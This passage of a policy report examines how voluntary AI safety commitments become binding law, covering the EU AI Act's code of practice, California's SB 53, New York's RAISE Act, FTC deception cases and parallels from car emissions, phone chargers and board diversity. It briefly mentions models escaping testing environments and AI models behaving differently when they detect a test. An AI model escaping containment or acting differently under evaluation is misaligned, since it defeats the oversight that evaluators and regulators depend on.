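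The EU was investigating both companies by October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents had raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the market, and a model still in testing may not be on the market yet. Signatories to the code go further by promising to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. If the Act does not cover models in testing, the code covers a dangerous period that the Act misses, and the AI Office would have little to enforce during it.

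Enforcement also depends on staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough specialists, the AI Office can collect a company's test results but will struggle to judge whether the tests were any good.

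### Whether the EU code counts as conversion

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act were already law when experts started writing the general-purpose AI code of practice, so the EU case is not a conversion of voluntary commitments in the usual sense. If every signatory abandoned the code, they would have the same legal duties as before, and so would Meta, which did not sign it. No finding about how well companies kept a promise brought those duties into force.

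If an obligation is binding only once someone can enforce it, the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act became binding on 2 August 2026. Before then, a provider that ignored them was breaking the law but risked little. Many of the practices also began as voluntary commitments. Companies at the 2024 Seoul summit agreed to publish safety frameworks and set risk thresholds, and signatories of the EU code now do similar work under a regulator's supervision.

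But the Act fixed the August 2026 date regardless of how companies behaved in the preceding year. EU lawmakers had also agreed on the Act months before the Seoul summit, so they were not responding to a failure of the promises made there. The arrangement is better described as a legal duty that companies can meet by a voluntary method.

A company required to "assess and mitigate" a risk has very little guidance on how to do so, because most of the practical detail is in the code. Fully converting the voluntary commitments into binding obligations in the EU would therefore mean making the code's method compulsory for everyone.

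The EU AI Act used to contain a power that might have made a voluntary code binding. The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". It was unclear whether this meant that every provider would have to follow the code, including those that had refused to sign, or only that following it was an accepted way to show compliance.

The Commission never used this power, which was the EU's most direct means of extending the code to companies that had not signed it. In November 2025, it asked lawmakers to remove the power. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) lists the removal among amendments meant to simplify the Act. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began.

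Article 56 still contains the Commission's power to impose common rules, but that power may have expired. The Commission may use it if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The wording is unclear about whether the deadline also applies to the second condition. If it does, the power ended when the Commission approved the code in 2025; otherwise, a finding of inadequacy in, say, 2028 could still lead to common rules.

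The same amending law avoids this problem for the codes on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission may set common rules if it finds such a code inadequate, and the provision contains no date. Copying that wording into Article 56 would give the EU a standing backup power for general-purpose models too. The Commission could still choose not to use it, but companies could no longer assume that one favourable assessment had permanently removed the threat of common rules.

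### How the code will change

Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office must encourage "review and adaptation" of codes of practice "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge. The Office expects to review the code for general-purpose models at least every two years, so the first review should come by the summer of 2027. The Commission and the AI Board must also regularly evaluate whether participants are achieving the code's objectives.

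Article 56 of the EU AI Act allows a code of practice to include key performance indicators, numbers that show whether a measure is working, and provides for participants to report against them where appropriate. The December 2024 draft contained such indicators, but the final code consists of commitments and more detailed measures, without a separate set of indicators. Reviewers can check whether a signatory wrote a framework or reported an incident on time, but they have no agreed figure for deciding whether the whole code has reduced risk enough.

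A stricter version of the code would probably also need new signatures, because the form companies signed refers to the code as published on 10 July 2025. A company that disliked the changes could decline to sign and argue that its existing practices are another adequate means of compliance. The AI Office could reject that argument, but it would have to make its case against each company separately. This gives signatories some power over the review, especially the largest ones, whose departure would embarrass the Commission.

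### Enforcing a company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Each framework must address ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risks, reduces those risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights, and manages danger from models that only its own staff use. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

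SB 53 adds some duties that don't depend on the framework. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and prohibits companies from making materially false statements about their compliance with their frameworks.

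The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if its own documents permitted the release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and brought the text close to California's.

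| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
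| Who can sue | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |

The New York office can make rules to carry out the law, which may let it respond to new developments faster than California's legislature can. But both states now depend mainly on what each company has promised. This approach spares legislators from choosing technical limits, lets companies adopt better methods without waiting for an amendment, and penalizes companies for breaking promises that used to be voluntary.

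SB 53's obvious weakness is that a company can rewrite its own promise. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for most of them. A company that has promised not to release a certain kind of model without two safeguards can change its framework to require only one. It does not have to notify California in advance or get anyone's approval. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

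Suppose a company loosens its framework on a Monday, releases a model on Tuesday and publishes the new framework four weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the old version still bound the company on Tuesday because it was the only one the public could see, but the statute doesn't clearly say so. It would be safer for a weaker promise to take effect 60 days after publication, with an exception for changes that fix an urgent danger. Companies already leave many changes out of their public explanations, so the notice should also identify each promise that the new version weakens.

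A second weakness is that the company chooses the wording of its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods.

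OpenAI may have been describing its intention accurately. But a law that enforces a company's own words gives every company a reason to prefer ambiguous wording. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a statute could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. Companies might respond by promising less, so the rule would work best alongside a legal minimum.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty equals about 17 hours of revenue for a company at the law's threshold of $500 million a year. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine. Even so, a company that expects to gain tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model a week early has little financial reason to wait.

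### Older law, contracts and approvals

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a long-standing policy of treating a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect the consumer's decisions. It has applied this policy to technology companies that broke promises about privacy and security. For example, it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a call decode it, while Zoom itself held keys that could unlock meetings.

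In a 2020 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Zoom agreed to a security programme and to outside assessments every two years, although no statute had required either. Such orders come closer to converting voluntary commitments into binding obligations than anything in the AI Act, because a company that breaks a promise comes under an enforceable duty.

FTC enforcement can be slow. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates a resulting order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating it. AI can change a lot in seven years, and the penalty also depended on the FTC being willing to return to the case.

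Deception law is easier to apply to AI promises that affect customers' choices. A claim that a chatbot is safe for children would clearly affect a parent's choice. It would be much harder to show that someone chose a writing assistant because its developer had promised to protect model weights from foreign spies. A false promise to investors might also violate securities law, but someone would still have to show that it mattered to the people who relied on it.

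A customer can avoid this problem by writing the promise into a contract. A hospital that buys an AI system could require the developer to publish an independent audit every year, and could cancel or claim damages if no audit appeared. The hospital wouldn't need to prove that anyone was misled. But normally only the parties can enforce a contract, and few customers have enough bargaining power to dictate terms to a frontier developer.

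The US government has already used contracts to regulate the behaviour of AI models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". New contracts had to include those principles, and a vendor that broke them could have to pay for removing its system. The White House's budget office issued detailed instructions that December. Congress passed no new law for this, and a president could use the same method to require safety audits.

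Procurement terms bind only companies that want to sell to the government, and the next president can change them. The sums involved may also be small. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their models for $1 for a year. The companies would not want to lose the users and influence they sought with these offers, but cancelling a $1 contract is a weak financial penalty for a safety breach.

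A regulator has more leverage when a company needs its approval for something valuable. OpenAI began as a charity, so its restructuring in October 2025 depended on the attorneys general of Delaware and California not objecting. They obtained terms that kept a safety committee under the charity's control, with authority to stop a model's release. The terms also required directors of the new for-profit company to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

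Those terms turned parts of OpenAI's public mission into commitments that state officials could hold it to. Few other companies can be bound this way, because most frontier developers have no charity to restructure. The bargaining also happens only once, and officials have much more influence before they approve a restructuring than afterward, so any later review should be written into the conditions of approval.

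### Canada's bridge to a missing law

Canada launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, in September 2023. Its stated purpose was to guide companies until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act came into force. The government had introduced that Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. Early signatories of the code included BlackBerry, the telecoms company Telus and the AI developer Cohere.

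The code covered accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and system reliability. Developers of publicly available systems agreed, among other things, to third-party audits before release. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, refused to support the code and said that Canada needed more builders, not more referees.

Bill C-27 was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and ended the parliamentary session, which also ended C-27 and other unfinished government bills. The code remained in place, and the government was still announcing new signatories two months later. In June 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would move away from putting too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. The companies had joined the code as a temporary arrangement, but it had become open-ended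 without anyone deciding that it should.

Canada's code failed because, like the 2023 White House commitments, it depended on legislation with no guaranteed date. The Canadian promise looked safer because a bill already existed, but ministers could not guarantee that the bill would pass, and the code had no provision for what would happen if it didn't.

Canada's voluntary AI code could have included a fallback that didn't need Parliament. For example, it could have stated that if Bill C-27 had not passed by 1 January 2025, federal departments would buy generative AI only from companies that had published the promised audits. This would have reached fewer companies than the bill, and a later government could have reversed it, but it would still have given signatories some reason to carry out the audits after the bill died.

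### Congress and the September bill

Congress has made some narrower AI commitments unnecessary by legislating directly. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has passed no comparable law on the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

Much of the federal debate has been about state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but a successful lawsuit or a federal statute could displace them. Companies might then lose the duty to follow their frameworks before any federal duty replaced it.

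The September 2026 bill would have created such a duty. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. The bill would have set up a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department and allowed fines of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $7.5 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

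Supporters failed to get the bill through the Senate on 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord. A bill can pass within five days of its introduction only if almost nobody opposes it, so the failure is weak evidence of how senators would vote after hearings and amendments. The companies therefore made their new promises without a federal law to back them.

Senators could have made the bill and the accord support each other by keeping the board and its penalties but delaying the audit duty for any signatory that published a completed independent audit by a fixed date. A signatory that had only hired an auditor by then would not have qualified.

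## Voluntary agreements that became law in other industries

Other industries have gone further than AI in turning broken promises into law, and their experience shows how long this can take and where it goes wrong. Four of the five cases here, on car emissions, phone chargers, illegal online material and disinformation, led to law of some kind. In the fifth, on the boards of British companies, the companies met their target and the government never imposed a quota.

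### The carmakers' promise

In July 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. The average new car in the EU had emitted 186 grams in 1995. Eleven manufacturers backed the promise, including BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. The Japanese and Korean associations later made matching promises for 2009. The EU wanted 120 grams and hoped that taxes and fuel-economy labels would help close the gap.

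The European Parliament had opposed any voluntary agreement on CO2 emissions from cars and asked for legal limits. The carmakers and the Commission agreed on a laboratory test, joint monitoring and an interim range of 165 to 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre for 2003. The range was only indicative, but the Commission promised a thorough review if the carmakers missed it, and said it would consider proposing a binding law (European Commission, 1998, *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars*).

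A few months later, the European Commission formally threatened legislation in *On the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999). It said it "intends to present a legislative proposal" if the carmakers missed the 2008 target or made too little progress toward it, unless it was satisfied that the cause lay outside their control. The carmakers could therefore blame a failure on outside events, and even if the Commission rejected that excuse, it could only propose a law that others would have to pass.

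The interim range was too easy. ACEA's members averaged 162.5 grams in 2003, beating the range, but a steady decline from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have brought them to about 158 by then, so they were already behind. Carmakers could fairly reply that new engines take years to reach showrooms. But to reach 140 grams by 2008 they now needed to cut 4.5 grams a year, and over the next three years they cut 2.8 grams in total. A European Parliament summary of the official assessments records that the carmakers met all their obligations from 1998 to 2004, but had to increase their efforts substantially to reach 140 grams.

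The European Commission gave up on the promise in February 2007, almost two years before the deadline. Its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) stated, "The voluntary agreement did not succeed", and announced that the Commission would propose a law. The final figures, in the Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010), confirmed this. ACEA's average for 2008 was 152.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean carmakers came much closer to the target in 2009, with averages of 142.6 and 141.8 grams, though a recession had changed what people bought that year.

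The law that followed, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), set an average of 130 grams, which applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. The original promise had been made by the association as a whole, so no single company could be said to have broken it. The regulation corrected this flaw by giving each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and charged it for every gram above that target. A company that sold a million cars in 2015 and missed its target by five grams would have owed €235 million, or €475 million under the rates that applied from 2019.

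The first year of binding limits began thirteen and a half years after the promise and nearly five years after the Commission decided that the promise had failed.

### Laboratory results and road emissions

Almost all manufacturers obeyed the new law. The few that missed their targets between 2013 and 2019 paid about €20 million in total, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024). Yet the auditors found that new cars' emissions fell by 16% in the laboratory between 2009 and 2019 but by less than 7% on the road, mainly because manufacturers had exploited loopholes in the laboratory test, which dated from the 1970s.

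The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracks the gap between official and real-world emissions by comparing official figures with the fuel that drivers actually use. According to ICCT figures cited by the auditors, new cars emitted 17% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2009 and about 38% more in 2018. A car certified at 120 grams would therefore have emitted about 140 grams on the road in 2009 and 166 in 2018. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) reports that emissions from new cars, excluding electric and plug-in models, fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022 on the official measure and by 5.8% on the road.

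The gap had also been growing under the voluntary promise. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts it at only 4% in 2001. Applying the 2001 and 2009 gaps to the EU's official averages suggests that emissions on the road fell by about 3% over those eight years, compared with 14% in the laboratory. This estimate is rough, but it means that much of the progress credited to the promise may never have happened.

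The 2009 regulation on carbon dioxide emissions from cars required the Commission to review the test by 2014 and propose changes so that it reflected how cars behave in real use. A new test became compulsory for new models only in September 2017, and its results first counted toward the targets in 2021, twelve years after the law. The Volkswagen scandal helped to speed up the change. In 2015 the company admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests and cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant, only during those tests. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test raise the same problem, although nobody has to program them to do it.

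The new test is better, but the gap between official and real-world figures can still widen. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 18% for combustion and ordinary hybrid cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the test assumes people drive on the battery far more than they do. The EU is responding by measuring real use directly. New cars have carried fuel meters since 2021, and the Commission has until the end of 2026 to work out how it could use their readings to adjust manufacturers' results from 2030.

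### One charger for every phone

Mobile phones in Europe used 30 different charging solutions in June 2009, when the European Commission brokered a memorandum in which the main manufacturers agreed on a common connector, micro-USB. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) credits the agreement with reducing the 30 solutions to three.

One of the three connectors belonged to Apple, which had signed the memorandum. Signatories could keep their own connectors if an adaptor was available, so Apple could comply and still sell phones that needed a different cable. A review of the signatories' compliance alone would have found few problems. The agreement also did little to reduce waste from unwanted chargers, because only a handful of companies offered phones without one.

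The signatories renewed the memorandum twice, and it expired in 2014. That year EU lawmakers gave the Commission power to make rules on common chargers, but the wording did not clearly allow it to impose a single connector. The Commission went back to negotiating. In March 2018 the industry offered a new memorandum that would have accepted a cable with USB-C at one end and a company's own plug at the other. The Commission thought this inadequate, and several members of the European Parliament blamed "vetoes of strong market players".

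The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022) made USB-C compulsory. The European Parliament's *Radio Equipment Directive* (2022) gives 2024 as the start for a range of devices, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2022) noted that laptops would follow in 2026. The requirement applied to phones from 28 December 2024, fifteen and a half years after the memorandum. Apple put USB-C in its new iPhones in September 2023, before the law applied, because the requirement was already certain.

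Waiting did have one benefit, since a law passed in 2010 would probably have required micro-USB, which USB-C has since replaced. The directive deals with this risk by letting the Commission change the required connector as technology develops, without a new vote on whether phones need a common charger. Lawmakers could have included the same power in a micro-USB law, and consumers would have had a common charger a decade earlier.

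### The codes that Australia refused

Australia created the power to impose rules before it asked companies for a code. Under its Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for eight sections of the online industry. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can register a code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". A registered code binds every company in its section, including those that did not help write it. If the Commissioner refuses a code, she can write a binding standard in its place.

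Commissioner Julie Inman Grant formally requested the first codes, covering the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content, in April 2022. The industry submitted its final drafts in March 2023, and two months later she accepted five and refused two. One of the refused codes was for messaging, email, gaming and dating services, and the other was for websites, apps and online file storage. She objected mainly that they did not commit services such as iCloud and Google Drive to look for known abuse images, which software can recognise by matching them against a database.

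She published draft standards that November. Apple and privacy groups objected that companies might have to weaken end-to-end encryption to scan private messages, and the final version made clear that they would not have to. The standards took effect on 22 December 2024, under 19 months after the refusal and two years and eight months after the original request. Companies that break a code or standard can now face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

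While the Commissioner was considering the eighth code, for search engines, Microsoft and Google announced that they were adding generative AI to their search engines, which the draft had not been written to cover. If she had approved the draft a few months earlier, it would have been out of date almost immediately. She delayed her decision, the industry rewrote the code to include AI-generated material, and she registered it in September 2023.

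The Commissioner judged the drafts before anyone had tried to carry them out, so this was not a case of a broken promise becoming law. The approach is attractive because a regulator can reject vague or easy promises at the start instead of dealing with them at a later review.

### Disinformation without a measure

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising bodies signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. Its 21 commitments included cutting off advertising money to those who spread disinformation, acting against fake accounts and making political advertising more transparent. The code included no figure for measuring whether the commitments were working.

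Companies reported many numbers. Facebook, for instance, said it disabled 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, up from 1.2 billion in the previous quarter. The increase might have reflected better policing or just more fake accounts. Outside researchers could not tell which, because they lacked the data to estimate how many fake accounts remained.

The Commission had planned to assess the code after its first 12 months. It published its assessment in September 2020, almost two years after the first companies signed, and found no shared definitions, no common indicators and too little access to data. A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The signatories also agreed to develop indicators of how common disinformation was on each platform. The first pilot results, from Poland, Slovakia and Spain, appeared in September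 2023. Twitter, by then called X, had the worst results, but it had left the code four months earlier.

On 1 July 2025 the EU's code of practice on disinformation became a recognised code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, which already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society. Regulators can now use the code as a reference point when judging whether a platform meets that duty, and the platforms' yearly audits must check the commitments they have accepted. Signing remains optional, as with the EU's code for AI. Companies could also choose which commitments to keep when the code's status changed, so fixing a date for promises to gain legal force gives companies a chance to drop the ones they dislike before then. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

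### Women on British boards

In February 2011 a government-commissioned review led by Lord Davies recommended that women make up at least 25% of the boards of the UK's 100 largest listed companies by 2015, up from 12.5% at the time. Davies preferred to leave the matter to business but said the government should reserve the right to impose something stricter. Campaigners and investors could follow progress easily because companies publish the names of their directors.

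Women's share of board seats reached 26.1% by October 2015. Of the 21 boards that had been entirely male in 2011, every one whose company was still in the group had at least one woman. Most of the change came from non-executive directors, who oversee a company without running it. Women held 31.4% of those seats but only 9.6% of executive ones. The target did not distinguish between the two, so companies were within its terms when they filled the posts that were easiest to fill.

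It is hard to say how much the threat of a quota mattered. Norway already had one, and the European Commission proposed one for the whole EU in 2012, but the British government opposed it. France passed a quota law in 2011, and women's share of seats on its largest boards rose from roughly 12% to 35% over about the same period, well ahead of the UK. British companies met their target, which was lower than France's quota.

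Later reviews set higher voluntary targets, and companies met those as well. In 2022, eleven years after the first target, the UK's financial regulator began requiring listed companies to state whether women held at least 40% of their board seats and, if not, to explain why. The rule makes reporting mandatory but does not impose a quota.

### Measure, date and power

| Case | Agreed measure | Fixed date | Power ready to use | Time from promise to binding duty |
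|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Yes, but open to gaming | 2008, with a check in 2003 | No; the Commission could only propose a law | 13 years 6 months |
| Phone chargers | A named connector, but adaptors counted | An expiry date, with no consequence | None until 2014, then a doubtful one | 15 years 6 months |
| Australian codes | A legal test that the regulator applied | Yes, for submitting the codes | Yes | 2 years 8 months |
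| Disinformation | No | An assessment after 12 months, which came late | No, until the Digital Services Act | 6 years 9 months to legal recognition; signing is still optional |
| Women on boards | Yes | 2015 | No; ministers could only threaten a law | No quota; a reporting duty after 11 years |

Australia was by far the fastest case and the only one in which a regulator could act without waiting for a new law. It also needed no numerical measure, because the Commissioner could point to a specific missing safeguard. Of the four agreements that led to law, the carmakers' had the best measure and the clearest date, but it still took more than 13 years. This evidence suggests that a regulator's existing power to act matters more for speed than a precise numerical measure.

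Five hand-picked cases cannot prove that, however. Agreements that became law are easier to find than ones that worked or lapsed without attention, and four of these five became law. Australia also had an easier subject, since hardly anybody defends child abuse images. Its conversion also looks slower if measured from March 2020, when several of the same companies endorsed voluntary principles against online child abuse. By that count it took four years and nine months, which is still the shortest of the four, but by a smaller margin.

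A good measure with a date does not guarantee success either. British companies met their target, but European carmakers missed theirs. The obvious difference is cost, since appointing a director is much cheaper than redesigning a range of cars. A weak threat of law may be enough to make companies keep a cheap promise but not an expensive one, as the theory of regulatory threats would predict.

Of the five agreements, the disinformation code is the most similar to the voluntary AI commitments. Google, Microsoft and Meta are involved in both, and in both cases the companies hold most of the evidence and experts disagree about how to define the harm, let alone count it. The Australian codes also involve some of these companies, and one of the two standards covers certain generative AI services. They are a weaker comparison because images can be checked against a database of known material,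 and no such database exists for dangerous behaviour by an AI model.

The car industry resembles the AI industry in that a few large competitors can design their products around a test. But car emissions have an undisputed unit of measurement, and cars change slowly enough that a rule could be years late and still be relevant. The charger case is useful mainly as an example of a power to update a technical specification, since a wrong plug is annoying rather than dangerous. Counting women on boards is nothing like judging a model's abilities, but it is very similar to checking whether a company has published an audit, so the British result is most encouraging for promises of that kind.

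### What larger studies found

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed voluntary environmental agreements in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003). It found that companies had met most of the targets, but that only a few agreements had improved the environment noticeably beyond what would have happened anyway. Companies tend to agree to what they already expect to achieve, so a review needs to estimate what would have happened without the agreement as well as check whether companies met their targets. The OECD also thought many agreements would work better if companies faced a real threat of other measures.

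The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a closely studied voluntary programme, in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association made members sign up to codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public, but for years it neither required outside checks nor expelled companies that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly, if anything. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

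However, a companion study of industrial accidents by the same two researchers found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies will probably do more voluntarily to prevent theft of their models than to prevent harm to people who have never used them, and commitments to prevent that harm most need a legal backstop.

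## Training compute as the benchmark

The carmakers and the European Commission agreed on a unit, grams of CO2 per kilometre. Nobody has an equivalent unit for the danger of an AI model, so lawmakers have used training compute as a substitute. A compute threshold was the first technical number in the rules for general-purpose AI, appearing in a US executive order in 2023 and in the EU's AI Act in 2024.

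### Why lawmakers chose compute

Before training a large model, a company has to reserve thousands of chips, often for months, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that the Act's recitals expect providers to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because they allocate compute at the planning stage. Model tests can't provide this information in advance because they can't be run until the model exists.

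Compute is also a single figure, and more of it has tended to produce more capable models. The relationship is regular enough that researchers speak of "scaling laws". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) adds that a compute threshold lets regulators focus on the most advanced developers and leave smaller ones alone.

For a language model, a common approximation is

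training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

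6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

which is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, just over it. The larger model would probably be only slightly more capable, but its provider would have all the extra duties in Article 55. The provider of the smaller one could add another 1.6 trillion tokens and still have none of those duties.

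Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, used this kind of calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters.

Another method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. A company with 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would cross the EU threshold in about two weeks. An auditor who had both sets of figures could compare the results, and a large mismatch would suggest that the company had left something out.

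### The thresholds in force

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the EU rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it does if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher and adds a test of the company's revenue.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
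| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. | The model is a frontier model. |
| Revenue test | None | The duty to publish and follow a safety framework applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. |
| Escape for a model above the threshold | The provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. | None |
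| Way to cover a model below it | The Commission can designate the model. | None |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature |

An EU provider has two weeks to notify the AI Office once its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. The provider can argue for an exemption at that point, but the model counts as a systemic risk unless the argument succeeds.

California's revenue test protects start-ups, but it also means that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train the most capable model in the world without ever having to publish a safety framework. This is plausible because investors have been willing to fund companies with nothing to sell.

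The United States acted first in the debate that led to both thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department chose a permanent definition. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed it by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

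California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said a key question was whether to base the threshold on cost and computation or to evaluate a system's actual risks.

Under both current thresholds, a developer can avoid coverage by training a model more efficiently. An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have prevented this by covering any model likely to perform as well as one that used 10^26 operations in 2024. But the state would have needed scores from model tests to apply that rule, and developers could no longer have counted operations to determine whether a model was covered.

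### How many models will cross

A threshold that catches five models makes a very different law from one that catches 200. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will have crossed each threshold by the end of 2028. Their median estimates are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. They worked in three steps:

1. They projected the total compute available for AI. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4 times. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, which produced about 4.1 times a year.
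2. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running existing models.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of it.

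The last step also requires a guess about how much of each year's training compute the largest run uses. GPT-3 used 46% of recorded training compute in 2020, while the largest run of 2022 used only 15%. If one company's run uses half the total, little is left for other runs to cross the threshold. Uncertainty about this share is one reason the ranges in the table are so wide.

| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
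|---|---|---|
| Count that Kumar and Manning cite for April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 2 with an estimate this high |
| Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| Their 90% range | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give a little over 100 at the end of 2028, well within Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

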